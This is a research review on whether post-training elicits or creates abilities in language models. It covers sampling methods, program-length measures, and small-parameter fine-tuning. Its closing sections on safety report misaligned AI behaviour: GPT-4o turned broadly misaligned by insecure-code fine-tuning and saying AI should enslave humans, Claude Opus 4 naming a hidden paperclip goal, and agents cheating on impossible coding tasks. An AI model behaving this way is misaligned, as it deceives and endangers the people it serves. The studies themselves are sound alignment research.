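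Weak baselines can exaggerate any of these gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning, scored 34.5% on MATH500 in Yue and colleagues' tests but 49.8% in a sampling study by Karan and Du. The trained versions scored almost the same, 74.4% and 74.0%, so reinforcement learning appeared to add 40 points in one study and 24 in the other, mostly because the base models' scores differed. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least have to beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt.

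Most of the evidence on both sides, including much of Yue and colleagues' work, comes from Qwen models. A result that depends on Qwen's pretraining data or its tendency to write code may not hold for a model without them.

### Drawing reasoning from a base model without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a better way of sampling could replace reinforcement learning. If training only makes a model favour responses it already finds likely, sampling from a sharpened version of the base model should have the same effect. They raised the probability of each complete response to a power, usually 4:

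$$p_{\text{sharp}}(y) \propto p(y)^4$$

The usual practice of lowering the temperature instead sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model can write only three responses: AB with probability 0.4, and BA and BB with 0.3 each. Sharpening token by token favours B as the first token, because its total probability is 0.6, and AB's share falls to 16%. Sharpening whole responses raises AB's share to 61%, because AB is the most likely complete response. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a likely early step can lead only to poor continuations.

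Calculating these probabilities exactly would mean considering every possible response, so the method approximates them. The model writes a block of text, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the new version if its probability compares well enough with the old one's, and repeats this ten times before adding another block. The process never checks whether the answer is right. On MATH500, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method that cuts the delay more than tenfold.

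| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 49.8% | 40.0% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% | 47.8% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 70.6% | 50.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

Power sampling achieved about 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning on both Qwen models, without losing the variety that helps at large $k$. Low temperature alone provided more than half of the gain, with no extra compute. The Phi result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because training barely improved that model's maths and made its coding worse.

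Power sampling has since done less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base against ordinary sampling at a temperature below the model's default. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution more closely than sampling can, and found that the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to do more than sharpen the base model in this way.

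Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from individual tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the responses, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the full gain. The Qwen Pilot Team had found a similar effect by swapping tokens between larger models.

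Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. The later substitutions mattered more, and the base model couldn't make them itself. When the researchers used its own top choices at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Training therefore changed a few choices that the base model usually got wrong, though it could write almost everything around them.

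The mixed responses also kept more of the base model's variety. At $k=256$, they solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Narrower coverage may therefore be a side effect of current training methods, and developers may be able to avoid it while keeping most of the accuracy.

### How many attempts should count

Under the definition that Li and Liu proposed in May 2026, whether these gains count as elicitation or creation depends on the budget. Their argument starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The ideal result of such training is:

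$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model's probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5$, or about 148. A 2% success rate becomes 75%, but a success rate of one in a million becomes only about one in 7,000.

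Li and Liu call the first kind of change tail reweighting and count it as elicitation, because the base model could already produce the answer with more attempts. Other answers lie behind what they call barriers, long series of unlikely steps like the 20-step example. To reach them, developers have to change how the model generates its attempts, for example with search, tools or rewards for partial progress. Li and Liu count this as creation, and they think reinforcement learning can contribute to it when developers combine it with such methods. If the base model has effectively no chance of producing a behaviour, rewards can't help until new information or a different kind of training gives it a realistic chance.

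The proposal shifts the dispute to the choice of budget without settling it. With a budget of 1,024 attempts, Yue and colleagues' AIME result is elicitation, because the base model could solve every problem the trained model could. With a budget of one attempt, some of the same improvement might count as creation. Li and Liu acknowledge that the boundary depends on the base model, sampling method, test and available compute, and that there is no single correct way to estimate it.

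Comparing the models at the same number of attempts may still be unfair. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' AIME tests, the trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so the base model could make about twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

How many attempts it is sensible to allow also depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A programmer with good unit tests can run them automatically to find the working version. Someone asking for medical advice would have no easy way to choose among 3,000 conflicting answers, so the ability would be practically useless to them. When users can't check the answers, accuracy on the first attempt is the more useful measure, and reinforcement learning often improves it a great deal.

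Frontier models are harder to test. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' comparison had 32 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the closed models that have proved open theorems, because they don't have access to the base models. A proof of an open theorem can't be a memorised answer, and if a proof checker has verified it, it can't be a lucky guess either. Those proofs show that the complete systems can produce new mathematics, but not how much of the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or search, or how many attempts the base model would have needed.

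## How much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model

Researchers can count bits instead of attempts, measuring how much information a developer must add to the pretrained weights to make a model good at a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used this approach to make the superficial alignment hypothesis measurable. Other researchers have improved models by changing a dozen numbers, or by changing all the weights at random and keeping the versions that performed better. Several of them found that larger models need smaller changes, which could help explain why larger models need less fine-tuning data.

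### Measuring a task by its shortest program

In the framework of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a task $T$ consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs and a scoring function $S$. For grade-school maths, the inputs are word problems, and $S$ gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its expected result on an input drawn from the distribution:

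$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

Task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

For word problems this length is presumably very large, because the program has to contain everything it needs, including some understanding of English. Access to a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards the length, can shorten it:

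$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, meaning that a program of at most $b$ bits can make it score at least $\delta$. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model, but a short program is enough to get a high score with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "short" or "high", so they plot the trade-off between length and score.

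No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so a working program gives only an upper bound on the task's complexity. Complexity without a pretrained model is even harder to estimate, because doing so would require a compact program that solves word problems from scratch. The experiments therefore measure only the program length with a model and rely on the plausible assumption that the tasks are complex without one.

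### Prompts, examples and adapters

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python and counted the script and any stored data, but not the standard software libraries. They used three types of program, matching the three kinds of evidence that supporters of the hypothesis had offered:

- Prompt programs store a few worked examples, sometimes with a description of the task as in URIAL, and put them before every question.
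- Data programs store training examples and fine-tune the model on them when they run.
- Adapter programs store the weights of a LoRA adapter that the researchers trained beforehand.

The model itself compresses the stored text. Arithmetic coding stores each token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.1 takes about 3.3. A better model predicts the same examples more accurately, so they take fewer bits to store.

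Prompt programs mostly gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, data programs at medium lengths and adapter programs at the longest. Ordinary adapters can't be very short. Even at rank 1, LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Storing them at 16 bits each would take 40 million bits, or 5 MB.

### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

The researchers tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They measured maths on GSM8K, English–French translation by BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations), and instruction following on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as "use only lowercase".

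| Pretrained model and task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, maths | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo3-32B, maths | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 KB) |
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Olmo3-7B, maths | 67.6% (its best) | 5 million bits (625 KB) |
| Olmo3-7B, instructions | 68.5% (its best) | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) |
| SmolLM3, maths | 58.4% (its best) | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) |

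Without adaptation, the three models had scored between 2.6% and 29.6% in maths, so 545 bytes made a large difference to Olmo3-32B. Most of those bytes may not be about maths. If the program is a prompt program, its script takes 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 bits, or 82 bytes, for the compressed prompt. At lengths like these, the measurement also depends on the programming language. Changing the language provably changes every task's complexity by at most some fixed amount, but that amount could easily be as large as the whole program.

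LIMA's 750,000 training tokens would take 1.5 million bits, or 188 KB, if each token took 2 bits on average. That is about 340 times the size of the 545-byte program, but smaller than many photo files.

The 6.2 GB program shows how loose the upper bounds can be, because its size mostly reflects how the researchers stored the result. It replaces all of SmolLM3's weights, about 3 billion parameters that take roughly 50 billion bits at 16 bits each. The maths dataset takes only about 30 million bits, so in principle a program of about 4 MB could store the dataset, repeat the fine-tuning exactly and arrive at the same weights.

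After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. The scores were also higher, with SmolLM3's best maths score rising from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

They acknowledge, however, that the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. A post-trained model may need a shorter program because its weights already contain information the longer program would have supplied. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, which could have added a lot of new information. The fall in program length is therefore weak evidence that post-training only draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

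### Replies to earlier critics

The definition resolves part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection that accuracy keeps rising with more fine-tuning data. Task complexity depends on the target score, so a short program can reach a good score even if a slightly higher score takes far more information. Olmo3-32B may be an example, as its largest programs did little better than 78.4%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also argue that some supporters of the hypothesis have made adaptation look more complicated than it is. BitDelta, a 2024 method, compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that would be 3 billion bits, 100 times the size of the maths dataset.

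Their third reply is to Chen and colleagues, who had counted an improvement as superficial only if a base model could gain it by training just its output layer to imitate a chat model. In Llama 2, training that layer recovered all of the improvement in safety but only part of the improvement in maths. With the retrained layer, the model matched the chat model almost exactly over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the original base model and the chat model differ most, but less closely after that.

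When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B for GSM8K, the resulting program was long and had poor accuracy. It was long because output layers have many weights. Llama-2-7B's, for example, has 131 million, which would take 2.1 billion bits to store. The researchers also see no reason to restrict the term "superficial" to knowledge that a single linear layer can reach.

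The criticism of length is fair, but the two tests measure different things. Chen and colleagues ask which part of the network has to change, and a very short program can change every layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also describe their own test as fine-tuning the output layer, whereas Chen and colleagues had the output layer imitate a model that was already good at the task. So the low accuracy on GSM8K doesn't contradict the earlier results.

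### A short program can run for a long time

Program length doesn't measure computing time. A few kilobytes of code could contain the rules of chess and train a neural network through a billion games against itself. If the network ended up playing well, the short code wouldn't show that it could play chess before those games. The definition handles this case correctly because the same code would work on a network with random weights. Chess would therefore have low complexity even without a pretrained model, and the hypothesis only concerns tasks that are complex without one.

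But suppose a pretrained model understands English and can't yet reason through a word problem. A short program could generate exercises, check the answers and train the model by reinforcement learning for a month. The same program would fail on a model with random weights, which wouldn't know English, so the task could still count as complex even though a short program is enough to adapt the pretrained model. By this definition, the pretrained model contained nearly all the information needed for the task, even though it learned to reason during that month. This is true in the sense that the axioms of geometry contain every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved, but it doesn't mean the model could already reason through word problems.

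Wang and colleagues came close to this in practice when they trained a model on a single problem about a sail. The problem, its answer and a training script could fit in a few kilobytes, but the model made over a million attempts at it. Li and Liu's definition would take those attempts into account, but task complexity does not.

This objection weakens the inference from short programs to stored abilities only when the program trains the model. Prompt programs don't. If the 545-byte program is one of these, as its length suggests, Olmo3-32B could already do most grade-school maths. Data programs do train the model, on anything from eight examples to the full dataset. As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same methods on a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights, and the best score was 1.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning can't teach maths to a model without pretraining, but it might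 still finish teaching a skill that the model partly learned in pretraining.

Adapter programs run quickly, but someone has to train the adapter first, in this case on as many as 395,000 examples, and task complexity doesn't count that training either. A short program would be much better evidence that the model already had the ability if the measure limited the time needed to find and run the program as well as its length.

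### How few numbers need to change

Researchers had found signs that pretrained models need only small changes before anyone formulated the superficial alignment hypothesis. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They started from a model's $D$ pretrained parameters, $\theta_0$, and trained a much shorter list of $d$ numbers, $v$. A fixed random projection $M$ spread these numbers across all the weights:

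$$\theta = \theta_0 + vM$$

They repeated this with different values of $d$ to find the smallest that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score. That value is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model. A program can regenerate the random projection from a single seed, so the list $v$ is nearly all it would need to store.

Their main tests were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP, which asks the same about two questions. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 with hundreds of millions of parameters. These are the intrinsic dimensions from the version of the method that also learned a separate scale for each layer:

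| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up 828 bytes. The 90% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because a model can get half of these yes-or-no questions right by guessing. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%, which is about three quarters of the way from 50% to 85%.

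Intrinsic dimension also fell steadily as Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model for longer. Across more than a dozen existing models, it tended to be lower in larger ones. They couldn't afford to train one kind of model at many sizes, so differences in pretraining may explain part of the trend. Without the separate scale for each layer, BERT-Large needed more numbers than BERT-Base on MRPC. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) has since applied the idea to reasoning in large language models, using the number of trainable LoRA parameters as the dimension.

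Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number further for maths. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which all layers can share. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

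Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that trained 13 parameters, and 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues give its starting score as 76%, but their table of results on several maths tests lists it at 88.2% before this training. Measured from 88.2%, the gain with 13 parameters is only about three points.

Their results on harder problems are better evidence. The table below shows how much of the improvement from full training the small updates recovered, averaged over six maths tests:

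| Numbers trained (7B / 3B) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 13 / 16 | 66% | 29% |
| 49 / 63 | 62% | 47% |
| 196 / 252 | 87% | 80% |
| 392 / 504 | 95% | 88% |

The larger model recovered more in every row with fewer numbers. These shares are approximate because the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another study. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen2.5-Instruct family needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their peak performance on GSM8K. They suggest that developers may be able to adapt trillion-parameter models to many tasks with a handful of numbers.

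How many trained parameters a model needs depends on more than its size. A maths-specialised Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters recovered only 29% of the improvement with 196 trained parameters. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Their main results come from instruction-tuned models, so they don't show what pretraining alone contributed.

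Supervised fine-tuning worked much less well with so few trainable parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution doesn't mark which of its words matter, so the model has to store irrelevant details along with useful ones. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K runs involved about 90,000 attempts, so the rewards supplied at most about 90,000 bits, or 11 KB. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

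### Finding good changes by chance

If many small changes to a model's weights would improve it, a developer might find one by guessing. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise $\epsilon$ to all of a model's weights. They defined solution density as the probability that the noise improves the model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\right]$$

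The density of good-enough changes rose with model size across Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Because a random seed determines the noise, a program can identify a good-enough change by its seed's position in a list. If one change in 1,000 is good enough, the list needs about 1,000 seeds and the position takes 10 bits, compared with 20 bits if one in a million is good enough. Each doubling of the density therefore shortens the program by one bit.

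Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, typically tries 5,000 of these random changes, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of problems, and takes a majority vote among the 50 resulting models. Identifying one of the 5,000 changes takes about 12 bits, and identifying the 50 it keeps takes about 400 bits. RandOpt didn't help GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion parameters, and helped a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only slightly. The gains grew rapidly starting at about 1.5 billion parameters, then shrank in stronger models that had less room to improve.

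Much of the improvement came from better formatting. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 19.0 points by fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 points by correcting wrong answers.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès et al., 2026) reproduced the gains and showed that they don't depend on finding better weights. The researchers left the model unchanged and added a fixed random bias to its score for each possible next token, then selected and voted as before. On MATH-500, this raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for random changes to all the weights. A majority vote over 50 ordinary samples, with no selection, reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from voting among varied answers. Voting also took 50 model runs per question, which is another use of compute that program length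 doesn't measure.

This weakens RandOpt as evidence that specialised models lie close to the pretrained one. But Gan and Isola measured density from individual changes, without voting, so the increase in density with model size still needs an explanation. Some of those changes may have improved only the format. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, and they don't rule out useful structure near the weights of larger models.

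### Compressing a finished update

A developer can also train an ordinary adapter and then compress it. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed LoRA adapters to find the smallest file that kept at least 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned on the same maths data, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits for each number in the original adapter, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 1.03. For an adapter with about 40 million numbers, that is about 2 MB and 5 MB.

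These two models are the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. David and colleagues compared three datasets across seven models and found that even the datasets' ranking from easiest to hardest to compress changed with the model. This supports defining complexity relative to a particular model, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do. But David and colleagues report no simple rule linking compressed size to model size, so this experiment doesn't add to the evidence that larger models need smaller changes.

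These two compressed files would still be roughly 80,000 and 200,000 times the size of Morris and colleagues' 26-byte update. Compressing an adapter after training is a different problem from searching for the smallest one that works, and supervised adapters may contain a lot that the task doesn't need. In one test, David and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems paired with explanations from other problems, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they compressed the adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the original model's. Compression removed much of the damage while keeping something useful, partly by reducing the adapter's overall change to the model.

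### From fewer bits to fewer examples

A small change to a model may still take many examples to find. Morris and colleagues trained their 13 numbers on all 7,500 GSM8K problems. But learning theory does connect the size of the change to the amount of data needed. Aghajanyan and colleagues used intrinsic dimension to bound how much worse a fine-tuned model can do on new examples than on its training data, and the bound doesn't depend on the model's total number of parameters.

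A simpler version of the argument counts bits. There are $2^b$ possible updates of $b$ bits. Suppose a developer fixes this set in advance and chooses the update that does best on $n$ independent training examples. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on new examples will be at most $\varepsilon$ below its training accuracy if:

$$n \ge \frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points takes about 7,400 examples for an update of 208 bits and about 3,800 for one of 104 bits. These figures are for the worst case, and models often generalise well from far fewer examples. But the number required grows almost in proportion to the number of bits, so if a larger model needs an update half as long, about half as much data gives the same guarantee. None of these experiments tested that prediction by measuring both the smallest update and the smallest sufficient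 dataset at several model sizes.

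## What the hypothesis implies for safety training

Zhou and colleagues used "alignment" to mean training a model to act as a helpful assistant. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests, so their experiment is weak evidence about safety. Developers now also use post-training to teach a model when to refuse, what to value and what character to have. Honesty is harder to check than a response's format, because it has to hold in situations that the training data never covered.

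The evidence on refusals mostly supports the hypothesis, since Llama-2's base model matched the chat version on tests of harmful output after only its last layer was retrained. It is less clear whether post-training also selects from values and character learned in pretraining.

### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns during pretraining to imitate a huge range of personas, including fictional AIs, because predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument requires representing what the character or writer believes and wants. In their account, post-training then narrows down which of these personas the assistant is.

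They describe this as updating on evidence. Each training example shows how the assistant answered a prompt $x$, and training favours the characters that would have given that answer, $y$. If $h$ is a hypothesis about the assistant's character, the idealised version is Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the assistant is honest and competent, 9% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. Asked for ordinary code, these characters would include a security flaw 1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. After two examples of flawed code, the probabilities become 1%, 36% and 63%. The change would also affect behavior outside coding, because a malicious character would lie and give dangerous advice. But if the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters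 would be about equally likely to supply it, and the examples would leave the probabilities almost unchanged.

Marks and colleagues don't think fine-tuning is only this kind of updating. Their persona account shares with the format hypothesis the idea that post-training selects among things the model learned in pretraining, so a small dataset can have a large effect. But if fine-tuning provides evidence about character, as the persona account holds, its effects should carry over to unrelated questions, whereas learning a format such as numbered lists shouldn't change whether a model lies. The persona account also claims less about abilities. It allows post-training to teach new ones, such as the syntax for calling external tools, so rising accuracy in maths doesn't count against it.

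Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd generalisations. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal.

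They also cite studies of the models' internals, which found that most features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) represent similar things before and after post-training. But they warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret with current tools, which would bias the evidence towards their view. One study found features specific to post-trained models, though these were under 1% of the total.

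A coin-flip test also suggests that post-training does more than pick a character. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin decides between a harmless task and a harmful one, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1%. Over many variants, its base model gave the two sides about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for the user's words. In a shorter summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the account explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that the account is complete or will still hold as post-training gets longer.

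### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the persona account is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans.

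If the model had learned only a way of writing code, it should have produced flawed code and otherwise behaved as before. The control experiments fit the persona account better. Training on secure code didn't cause the broader change in behavior, and neither did training on the same flawed code when users had explicitly asked for flawed code.

The effect doesn't require safety training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The fine-tuned base model answered everything with code, so they had to put the questions inside a programming task, which made misaligned answers harder to tell apart from insecure code.

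The 20% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o misbehaved. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data drew less harmful responses after the fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, also reduced misalignment by about half on average.

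Simply prompting models to be evil produced no such consistent pattern, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. For the fine-tuned models, the −0.73 correlation overstates how well distance predicts the response to any single prompt, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the best-performing layer of each network.

This is good evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil character. It is weaker evidence against Marks and colleagues' account, which allows the assistant's character to vary with context, although that flexibility also makes the account harder to refute. Earlier training still has a large role in Li and colleagues' result, because the model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts where the bad behaviour will spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found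 that the pretrained model's activity could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models and a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1. They also cite a study of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which found that the rate rose with model size except in the Gemma family. Another study, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found less misalignment in larger models, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

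Schreiber and Goldstein tested a wider range of sizes, using GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had a judge score both on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap between the two scores measures the effect of the insecure code beyond the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. The gap was significant in both training runs for only two of the 12 open models, and in one run for three more. The last column below converts their training steps into examples, at 128 per step.

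| Model | Parameters | Average gap | Examples seen at the last checkpoint before a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.74 | 1,000 in both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.82 | 4,600 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.12 | 1,500 and 3,100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.53 | 3,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.67 | 4,100 |

The correlation between the gap and model size was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for reckless medical advice. Apart from DeepSeek's base model, the larger models in the table also became misaligned after fewer examples, as we would expect if larger models need less data to learn unintended lessons as well as intended ones. But this evidence is weak, because it rests on seven runs, the models differ in much more than size, and a larger gap is easier to detect early. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters,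 so size can't explain why one was so much more susceptible. Models that started out better aligned also worsened more, even after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for size.

They found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared, so stopping early would usually have prevented it. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because their Qwen model kept improving at the task after misalignment began. The training data may matter more than the stopping point. When trained on medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned before reaching 90% of their final task performance.

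### Putting good examples into pretraining

If post-training selects a character from pretraining, the pretraining text about AI should affect the resulting assistant. If post-training can instead set a model's values by itself, models with the same post-training should behave alike, whatever their pretraining data. The format hypothesis is about knowledge and capabilities, so it doesn't clearly favour either outcome.

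Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One saw ordinary text, and another saw text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved either badly or well. The researchers then had the base models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

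| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text (9% against 34%), as the persona account predicts.

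After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Their post-training wasn't a strong test of whether pretraining effects last, because its safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic content, not deception or power-seeking. The added documents lowered average scores on capability tests by two to four points. Tice and colleagues also found that reading about aligned AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

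OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test closer to commercial practice. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Using 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, or about 340 million tokens, they trained one copy on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this midtraining stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, with no safety training.

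On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On tests where models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks on which they could cheat, the average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected results on the chat and agent tests more than the documents did.

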